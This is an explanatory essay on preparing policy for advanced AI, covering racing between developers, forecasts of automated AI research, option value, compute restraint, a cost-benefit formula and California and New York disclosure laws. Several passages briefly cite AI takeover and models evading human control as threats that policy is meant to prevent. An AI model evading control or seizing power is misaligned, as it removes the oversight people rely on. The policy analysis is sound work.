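# Preparing for Advanced AI: Policy Work on Coordination, Control and Early Action

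## What policy work on advanced AI is and who takes part

Policy work on advanced AI is the effort to prepare governments, companies and international bodies for AI systems much more capable than present ones, before anyone knows when those systems will come or what form they will take. It covers laws, agreements between companies, treaties between states, inspection and emergency planning. Most people who do it work in government departments, think tanks and university centres, or on the policy staff of the companies that build AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the field an early outline in *AI Governance* (2018). He distinguished AI governance, the study of the institutions in which people build and use AI systems, from AI safety, the study of how to build them.

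Dafoe treats the dangers as a policy problem because he sees them as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that trains a dangerous model would bear only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still shares in the risk. They conclude that fairness also entitles her to a share of the gains.

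### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every task. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains, a definition that *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) repeats. People who forecast when AGI will arrive often use a narrower or more demanding definition, so a forecast means little without its definition. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

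Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used for AI. Developers use it for training and inference. In training, they run very large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. The same chips can often do both, so a company that finishes a training run can then use its data centres to run many copies of the model.

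A model's weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer can therefore lose control of a model through a single theft, and cannot take back an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide, because it takes large data centres and specialised chips from a handful of suppliers.

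### Who can decide what

In his literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas sorts the options by who the key actors are, what levers each holds, and how others might influence whether those actors use them. A research institute, for instance, holds almost no levers, but it may have influence with an official who holds several.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most immediate power. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They choose what to train, how much compute to spend on safety work, whether to release a model or publish its weights, and which outsiders can test it. They can also stop training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of theirs in 2026. Where no law requires them to disclose information, they decide what outsiders learn.

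Chip makers and cloud firms supply the computing power that AI developers use. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies machines that TSMC needs to do so. These companies can choose their customers, within the law, and could build security features into the hardware. Cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out compute, so they can see which customers rent a lot of it and can refuse to serve them. Google is a developer, a cloud firm and a chip designer, which complicates any scheme that relies on one kind of company to monitor another.

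The US government has unusual power over these firms because so many of them are American. The executive branch can restrict chip exports, set conditions on what it buys and negotiate with companies, though the accord it signed with six of them in September 2026 is voluntary. Binding duties on developers generally require a statute from Congress or a state legislature, such as the one California passed for frontier developers in 2025. Courts later decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers and who is liable when an AI system does harm, and their rulings can shape company behaviour years before a legislature acts.

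China's government regulates AI services offered to its public, steers investment, and has far more informal influence over its companies than the US government has over American ones. Any serious international limit would have to include both countries, and in September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on AI. The European Union acts mainly through its AI Act, which places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Britain has no comparable statute and exerts influence largely through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Smaller states can matter a great deal when they host part of the supply chain. The Dutch government, for example, licenses the export of ASML's machines.

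AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have expertise and some access to unreleased models, but for the most part they depend on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Research organisations draft proposals, brief officials, and train people who later work in government or at developers, but they cannot compel anyone to act.

### Three problems that keep coming back

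Suppose two developers would each like six more months to test a new model. If both take the time, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it falls behind its less careful rival. Each may therefore rush, even though both would prefer to wait together, because neither can be sure the other will wait. According to Bostrom and colleagues, such a race reduces investment in safety research, willingness to accept delay while engineers install and test controls, and the use of control methods that require extra compute or lower performance. States can face the same difficulty, depending on what they want. If a government would rather win than see everyone slow down, assurance alone will not solve the problem.

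Then there is power. A small number of people may end up deciding what the most capable systems do. Bostrom and colleagues give two mechanisms. The first to build superintelligence might gain an advantage that nobody can later overturn, and automated security and surveillance might let a regime survive without the support of soldiers, officials or the public. The second worry also heads Dafoe's list of four catastrophic risks, under the name "robust totalitarianism". (The other three are war between great powers, AI systems whose aims conflict with human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition.)

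Measures that address one of the two problems can worsen the other. One policy goal Bostrom and colleagues set is "conditional stabilization", which means that somebody must be able to step in if the world would otherwise destroy itself through failed coordination. They say this may require intensive global surveillance, or a single decision-making body that no one can challenge. Either would alarm people who fear concentrated power, and advocates of strong international control still have to answer that objection.

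The third difficulty is timing. Bostrom and colleagues note that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to create. Dafoe says in his talk *Governing the AI Revolution* that the field has to find solutions by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". He imagines a leading laboratory concluding that a big push could bring superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. A government that started designing an inspection agency then would finish too late, but before then it would have no proof that it needed one. Expert predictions are not a reliable guide either. Dafoe recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. Penicillin took about ten years to go from Fleming's discovery to a convincing demonstration and a major funder.

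None of this shows that acting early is always right. Bostrom and colleagues themselves warn that legislators may rush through ill-conceived regulation, and that sound regulation may fail to keep up. Opponents of early rules cite the first danger, while supporters cite the second.

### How the questions changed

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote the first version of their paper in 2016, as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, and addressed it to states, technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations. They assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century and asked what anyone should then want from policy. To appeal to readers with different politics, they declined to choose a moral theory. Instead, they looked for a way to adjust the priorities people already have. Let X be the emphasis a person now gives to a goal such as economic equality,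 and let Y be the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. They sought a function f such that f<sub>Y</sub>(X) is the emphasis the same person should give the goal in those circumstances. If f simply adds something to X, everybody should move in the same direction, wherever they started. They concede that if f differs for every ideology, it is only a lookup table and the method has failed.

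Their income example is a case where it works. Giving 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year each would cost about $304 trillion, several times the world's 2017 output of $81 trillion. If output grew 50 to 75 times over, roughly six doublings, the same payment would take 5% of it. Someone who cares only slightly about equality and rejects such a scheme today because of its cost would then have good reason to support it. The argument depends entirely on this growth, which the authors assume without trying to prove.

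Dafoe's 2018 agenda shifted the focus from what policy should aim for to what researchers need to find out. He divided the questions into three groups and compared them to planning a city. Technical work is like learning the price and strength of steel. Studying politics is like learning what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. Work on "ideal governance" is like drawing up the master plan. He told readers not to expect strong advice about priorities, and most of the document consists of questions. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Dafoe then directed at Oxford, called the field "in its infancy" that year.

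By 2019 the emphasis was moving towards near-term action. In a set of slides, Dafoe (2019) defined policy as the translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. In 2022 GovAI set up a team of Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Lennart Heim to do this. GovAI said that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years", and bet on three topics: compute, and whether controlling chips gives governments useful influence over AI; how companies should govern themselves; and which present-day regulation would help with later systems. One of the team's methods was to start from a desirable outcome, such as an effective treaty, and work backwards to the steps that would make it more likely. Another was to ask what to do today to prepare for a possible event, such as an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme.

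Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of the questions. He found that researchers had organised more of the literature around describing the problem than around drafting concrete proposals. That imbalance matters more in 2026 because the laboratory in Dafoe's thought experiment looks less hypothetical.

### The position in late 2026

The most discussed evidence concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If those better systems then speed up the next round, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between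 March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

That figure is uncertain. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both factors would exaggerate the acceleration. Further automation of research could have the opposite effect.

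METR followed on 20 November with new measurements of public models, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents as evidence on the same question. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the figures to the news site The Information. The models did badly on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

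OpenAI's internal figures are lower but perhaps more informative, because they come from real research work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

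In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks favour tidy tasks which a machine can mark right or wrong, that real work is messier, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the popular extrapolations predict. He seems right about the current level of ability, since an agent that fails at half of its three-hour assignments is not yet a substitute for a researcher. However, the agent's success rate doubled in seven months.

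| Measure | Earlier | Latest (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of improvement, well-defined tasks (METR) | 1× (March 2024 to October 2025) | about 2×, plausibly 1.3× to 3× |
| OpenAI agents' success, research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% |
| OpenAI agents' success, research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% |

Forecasters have reacted strongly to METR's report. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's report as evidence of an acceleration of 1.7 times due to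 AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. They also forecast a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a stricter standard than AGI.

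That is a large revision to base mainly on one report. If AI's share of the speed-up is 80%, METR's plausible range implies an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2 to 2.6 times, and the low end would be much less startling. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the update is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

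Older surveys of researchers gave much later dates. In 2018, Bostrom and colleagues cited one survey that found human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050, and another that found the same for 2060. Dafoe, using a survey that asked about AI better than all humans at all tasks, reported chances of roughly 10% within a decade and 25% within two, and cautioned that nobody knew whether the respondents were good at estimating probabilities. These surveys predate all the evidence above, so they deserve less weight now, but the definitions also differ, and a superhuman AI researcher could arrive well before machines can do every kind of work. Mowshowitz concludes from the range of forecasts that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

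## Choosing what to do now when the future is uncertain

Mowshowitz's test rules out bad plans, but an official with a fixed budget must still choose between hiring evaluators, tracking chips, drafting a law and waiting. Most people who write about that choice rely on option value, which is the value of keeping a later choice possible, whether or not anyone ever uses it. A vaccine factory on standby has option value even in a decade without a pandemic, but it costs money every year and somebody may later run it badly.

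### A procedure

Start with the outcome, and state it narrowly enough that somebody could later check whether it happened. "Safe AI" is too vague. "If the United States and China agree to limit training, each can tell within six months whether the other is complying" will do. Next, list the futures in which the action has to work, including some where AI progress stalls. Then put five questions to each candidate:

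1. How long after the decision would the measure become usable? This is its lead time.
2. Who would have to agree to undo it?
3. What does it cost today, in money, lost innovation and political effort?
4. Could it do more harm than good? If nobody can tell, the measure has sign uncertainty.
5. What could a reckless company or an abusive government do with it?

Measures that take a long time to set up but are easy to undo are strong candidates for early action. A measure that takes a fortnight to set up can usually wait, since officials will know more later. But waiting means relying on others to act later. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?*, an online discussion of what to leave to people in the future, does not assume that people do useful things as soon as they become possible. But the commenter thinks it is often safe to bet at over 90% that somebody will do a useful thing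 once it has become very easy.

Reversibility matters for deregulation as much as for regulation. In June 2025 Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. It would therefore have been unlikely to repeal the ban, or to pass federal rules in its place.

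### Which futures to plan for

Nearcasting is the simplest way to get a list of futures. The planner assumes that very advanced AI arrives in a world much like today's, perhaps soon and through methods that developers already use, and asks who should do what. The planner assumes this for convenience, not as a forecast. It is hard to say how dangerous AI will be at an unknown date decades away, but if the date is near, the planner can name the companies, agencies and laws involved.

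Nearcasting isn't always a reason to pass laws early. Governments find it harder than companies to get rid of rules and projects that no longer make sense, so a law written for the conditions expected in 2030 may still apply in 2035, even if conditions are very different by then. This is a reason to prefer steps with a limited downside. Governments could train and hire people who understand the risks, collect intelligence on AI abroad and fund safety research, while avoiding any big push to make AI more capable.

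How well the assumption holds depends on the path to AGI. According to Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*, if companies quietly automate their own research, AGI will arrive while the main decision-making institutions have changed little. In that case, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important, and preparing for a coordinated slowdown may be worthwhile. If AI transforms the economy first, it will be a far bigger political issue by the time anyone can build AGI, and nobody can yet say which AI questions will dominate. Both paths are partly under way in late 2026, as companies are automating their research and governments already discuss AI at summits.

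The AI Futures Project's staff consider several possible futures at once and sort them into four plans. Marsh describes these plans in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the group.

| Plan | Who leads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, by agreement | Slow development together and verify each other's compliance |
| B | The US government, with no strong agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, sabotage uncooperative projects, then use the lead for automated safety research |
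| C | One or more companies with some concern about safety | Gather compute and pull ahead, to buy time for safety work later |
| D | Competing companies, with an unconcerned one in front | Race to superintelligence while a handful of employees work on the risks |

Marsh thinks C or D is most likely and A least likely, but that A would be much better than the others. He writes that takeover by AI or by a human dictator is "at least half as likely" under A as under B, by which he presumably means at most half as likely, though he offers no calculation. He worries that a race under B has no good way to end. The United States could try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust. China could anticipate either move and escalate. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production.

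The group tests a proposal by tracing its effects through each future to see whether they stay good, a method Marsh calls scenario scrutiny. Many attractive proposals do badly. For example, data centres secure enough to resist a foreign state would make the theft of model weights much less likely. But poor security also lets outsiders see what a company is doing, so Marsh fears that good security could make a secret acceleration more likely. It could also intensify the race, since a developer that expects its model to be stolen has less reason to push ahead. Winter and Bullock favour the measure because they think a government cannot keep the option of controlling a model once a rival has the weights. Their case seems stronger when the company running the secret project already reports to its government, and Marsh's when nobody inside the government knows what the company is doing.

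Bargaining poses a related problem. Suppose the US government strengthens its position in a possible race, for instance through export controls on chips. China then has more to fear from racing and more reason to seek a deal, while the United States has less to fear and less reason to seek one. Marsh concludes that the extra strength may help if the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, but may shrink the range of terms both would accept if they are already close to agreement. Whether it makes a deal more likely therefore depends on what each government privately wants, and neither has much reason to reveal that.

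Plans A to D all assume that superintelligence is within reach, but the procedure also calls for considering a future in which progress stalls or AI spreads slowly. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see a fairly mundane extension of software tools. A measure that is worthwhile only if full automation is coming may still be worth funding, but anyone requesting the money should state that condition.

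### Building capacity before using it

Radical optionality is Winter and Bullock's name for a strategy that avoids heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate well later. They define transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They assume that it may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

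In a preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Leaving it out of the final essay makes the strategy easier to promote, because a pessimist can accept the other four. Bullock (2026) says in a later article that even people who want strict rules now should prefer his approach to the status quo. The final essay still relies on an optimistic rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually turned out well in the long run.

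Winter and Bullock argue against two rival approaches, leaving AI to the market and regulating it in anticipation. They object to the first because AI may come to matter as much on the battlefield as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private buyers own. They object to the second because governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once.

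Their own list consists of reporting and transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, information sharing, government testing, better hiring, security standards for model weights, and definitions that an agency can update. They say these would cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. For example, they say one proposed federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. This probably understates the work a little, since someone has to run the evaluations reported in the email, and they concede that audits would burden companies more.

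The weak point of radical optionality is timing. Its advocates want to start now because the measures take time to put in place, but that delay also limits what starting now can achieve. If an agency needs four years to become competent and the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the agency will not be ready for the events it was meant to handle. Advocates should therefore put the quickest measures first and have an answer ready in case the rest arrive late.

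*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that is generally enthusiastic about technology, produced it after more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute takes pacing to mean that experts set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move researchers and compute into safety work, defences or useful products. AI could still improve much faster under such a scheme than it does today.

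The Institute wants early measures to meet five conditions. They should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They should not penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

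Fist, Khan and colleagues then offer 23 recommendations that they call low-regret. Seven would extend the American lead over China, and six would develop the technology for verifying agreements. Three concern the government's expertise, and two each concern transparency, resilience and diplomacy. The last is for CAISI, the US testing centre, to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they admit that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. That is a decent reason to prepare for pacing without committing to it, though the argument depends mostly on the preparations having few drawbacks.

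The 23 recommendations may not all be low-regret. Building defences against computer attacks and pandemics would be useful in almost any future. But the largest group, with seven recommendations, aims to extend the American lead. It includes the export controls, and Marsh cannot determine whether these do more good than harm. The Institute argues that a longer lead would give more time to manage the risks, which is true if the leader uses the time that way. A reader who trusts the leader less than the Institute does, or who cares most about an early deal with China, could reasonably call some of these seven high-regret.

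### What waiting could cost

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether major governments could still restrain AI development if they came to think it unacceptably dangerous. He considers a form of restraint in which states would cap the compute used in training, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the cap, and verify that other states were doing the same. He identifies 15 ways this kind of restraint could become much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each one is.

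| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; new paradigms and inference scaling; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of autonomous models |
| Difficult (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; social dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
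| Reversible (4) | Subversion of chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

More efficient methods are a problem for a cap on compute because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of between 27 and 216,000. A cap would have to fall at a similar rate to catch the same abilities, and eventually it would cover machines that small firms or individuals own.

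Dangerous models are hard to control once they have been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Even a developer that had deleted all its copies could not prove this to a rival state. Barnett concludes that restraint has to come before such a model is trained. Afterwards, governments would have to monitor inference, perhaps on very small clusters.

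The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he gives no scoring method. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is very broad. It covers models that can do great harm directly, models that could substantially help to develop harmful ones, and models that somebody could modify into either. Given METR's estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, a strict reader could argue that developers have already built models that meet this definition, but Barnett treats existing systems as safe to keep running.

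Barnett finds no visible point of no return on any pathway. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Developers cannot tell what a system will be able to do before they train it, and nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act early to preserve their options rather than wait for clearer evidence.

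This is a good argument against waiting for an unmistakable signal, because the signal may come after the threshold, and a government that waits can lose the option to act without noticing. It is a weaker argument for any particular measure. Since the threshold is invisible, it could be fifteen years away, and a measure adopted now would impose burdens for fifteen years before it helped. We may also have passed the threshold already, in which case the measure would achieve nothing. Early laws can also be hard to reverse, as the worry about outdated rules suggests. Acting early is easiest to justify when the loss would be permanent and the measure imposes little burden and is easy to cancel.

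Most of Barnett's own recommendations roughly fit that description. He wants governments to track chips, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, fund monitoring technology, learn what AI systems can do, and talk to rival powers. But most of these measures affect the pathways he rates as difficult or reversible. None would slow the discovery of better training methods or, by itself, stop a company from training a dangerous model. If his ratings are right, cheap preparation protects the most fragile options only when a government is also willing to impose restraints soon after it gets a warning.

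### When preparation pays

A small formula helps with the comparison. Let C be the cost of preparing, p the chance that the government will need the measure, and d the increase in the chance that it is ready in time. V is the value of having it in use when needed. Let M be the expected cost of misuse. Preparation pays when

p × d × V > C + M.

Suppose a measure costs $200 million, enough to fund CAISI for about 2.4 years at the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends. The government has a 10% chance of needing the measure, and starting now raises the chance that it will be ready by 20 percentage points. Ignoring misuse for now, p × d is 0.02, so V must exceed $200 million divided by 0.02, or $10 billion. That is about 0.01% of world output in 2017, so anyone who takes catastrophic risk at all seriously will think V easily exceeds it.

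The risk of misuse makes the measure somewhat harder to justify. A 1% chance that someone abuses it and does $10 billion of harm adds $100 million to its expected cost, which raises the required value to $15 billion.

Lead time affects d. If officials could start in two years and be just as likely to finish in time, d is close to zero and they should wait. If the measure takes three years and the crisis comes in one, d is also close to zero. Forecasts of an earlier crisis therefore strengthen the case for quick measures and weaken it for slow ones.

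Uncertainty about whether a measure will help or harm weakens the case for it more than its cost does. Suppose the measure has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is then a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), so V must exceed $50 billion to justify the cost. At even odds the expected benefit is zero, so no value of V is large enough, and if harm is more likely than help, a larger V makes the measure worse.

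The formula can also be used to test Winter and Bullock's more dramatic claim that, even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost a thousand times over. For a $200 million programme, V would have to be about $4 trillion, which is not absurd for something on the scale of the industrial revolution. For a $200 billion programme, it would have to be about $4,000 trillion. Winter and Bullock are probably right that governments spend too little on this, but their argument does not justify almost unlimited spending. It also works only for measures that merely waste money when they fail, because a 95% chance of failure matters a great deal if failure does harm.

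### Three measures across four plans

The same method can compare a chip registry, a statutory limit on training, and a US government AGI project. Marsh recommends the registry and doubts the government project, while Barnett bases his whole regime on a training limit. Neither compares all three, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| | Chip registry | Statutory training limit | Government-run AGI project |
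|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Needed to check for hidden compute | Needed to carry out the deal at home | May look to China like preparation for a race |
| Plan B | Useful for planning, but also a possible target list for sabotage | Conflicts with building a lead unless the leader is exempt | Fits the plan, and concentrates power |
| Plan C | Some use, mainly if the government steps in later | May hold back a cautious leader while foreign rivals continue | Replaces a fairly cautious company with an unknown manager |
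| Plan D | Little immediate use | Could help a lot, but is unlikely to pass | May end the domestic race, with an unprepared government in charge |

The registry, a record of where AI chips are and who owns them, does best. Future officials could stop keeping it. Its usefulness depends on starting before many more chips disperse, which gives it a high d. It carries some risk, because a list of a rival's data centres could help anyone planning to attack them.

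The training limit has a wider range of outcomes. It is indispensable under Plan A, but a number fixed in a statute can quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The final run is only part of a model's cost, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Changing the figure would have required a new bill. A better early step is a law that lets an agency set and update a limit but takes effect only after a specified trigger. This keeps most of the option value, although it also gives unelected officials a lot of discretion over an important industry.

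Marsh grants that a government project might reduce racing between American companies, but he worries about incompetence and the concentration of power. He also doubts that it would solve the safety problem unless the people who design and lead it prioritize safety. It would be by far the hardest of the three measures to undo. A government project is a poor choice before anyone knows which future is coming, though someone who expects Plan B anyway may still want one.

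### Objections

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this framing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that AI changes society only as fast as organisations learn to use it, which tends to take decades, and that people keep plenty of control along the way. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it whatever its source. They distrust policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, because such policies concentrate power and leave society exposed when a single barrier fails.

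Evidence supports their view. Naam's reading of OpenAI's figures suggests that AI performance on messy real work lags well behind benchmark results, and adoption of new technology is often slow. But resilience also takes time to build. The Institute for Progress estimated in August 2026 that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. In biology, the Institute expects attacks to remain cheaper and faster than defences, though it concedes that studies up to mid-2025 had found no significant help for novices trying to make weapons.

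The disagreement is about whether harm can arrive faster than defences. If it can't, resilience is enough and little is lost by having a chip registry that goes unused, but if it can, the ability to restrain development is very important. Better information and stronger computer security are worthwhile in both cases, so a government can pursue them before the disagreement is settled. It would have to decide which view to act on before imposing a tight training limit.

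Critics of government intervention object instead that "keeping options open" favours later restriction. They argue that officials who already have a registry, inspectors and a draft order will find it much easier to impose a halt, and so will do it more often. Barnett mostly accepts the premise when he writes that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it. The measures he proposes to keep governments' options open would also take options away from others in the meantime. To keep chips easy to track, for example, he suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services, even though a start-up may want its own machines.

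Winter and Bullock discuss the fear that regulators given new powers will imagine problems to use them on. They reply that testing and whistleblower protection leave little room for abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They left broader emergency powers off their list because they take the danger of abuse seriously. The Institute for Progress's reply is probably better. It argues that an unprepared government may still restrict AI. New York has already paused permits for very large new data centres, and fourteen states are considering moratoriums. A government that can target a dangerous activity has at least some alternative to blocking data centres.

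That answers the complaint for information and expertise, but only partly for monitoring equipment and enforcement powers. Legislators who want to be even-handed could give the equipment and powers an expiry date, and could also protect the option of going faster. The Institute's recommendations on electricity supply and data centre construction protect that option, which may be why its list appeals to people who would reject Barnett's.

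Finally, it may be impossible to foresee long-range effects at all. A measure that helps in 2027 may provoke a rival in 2029 or strengthen a bad government in 2035, and no formula can include a consequence that nobody has thought of. The usual reply is to prefer measures that pay off soon and that later officials can cancel. This is sensible, because such measures rely on shorter chains of prediction, but it only reduces the problem. Marsh admits that even hiring knowledgeable people, about the mildest proposal in this field, could make bad regulation or a seizure of control over the industry more likely. He considers this a minor drawback because the United States is fairly resistant to coups, but that judgment is also a long-range forecast.

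## Giving governments the information and expertise they will need

Governments would benefit from better information about AI whether or not it proves dangerous, but a handful of companies hold most of that information. To act in time, a government needs to know at least five things, which developers usually learn first.

| What a government needs to know | Who holds it now | How a government could get it |
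|---|---|---|
| What a model can do before its release | The developer, and any institute it invites to test | Testing agreements, or a legal right to test |
| How a developer uses models it has not released | The developer | Regular confidential reports; employees |
| How much AI research AI systems do | The developer | Agreed measures, ideally with an outside check |
| How well a developer protects its model weights | The developer and its cloud provider | Security reviews; intelligence on would-be thieves |
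| What has gone wrong | The developer, or sometimes the victim | Incident reports; employees; victims |

According to the Institute for Progress, companies disclose most of what matters about automated AI research voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. American reporting laws also do little to reveal what Chinese developers are doing, so the Institute wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint unit that could warn leaders when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk.

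### Two state laws

The main American disclosure laws for frontier developers come from California and New York. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law starts with transparency, to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the first version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version with a text that copies most of California's definitions.

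Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, protect unreleased weights and manage internal use. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

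| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
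| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

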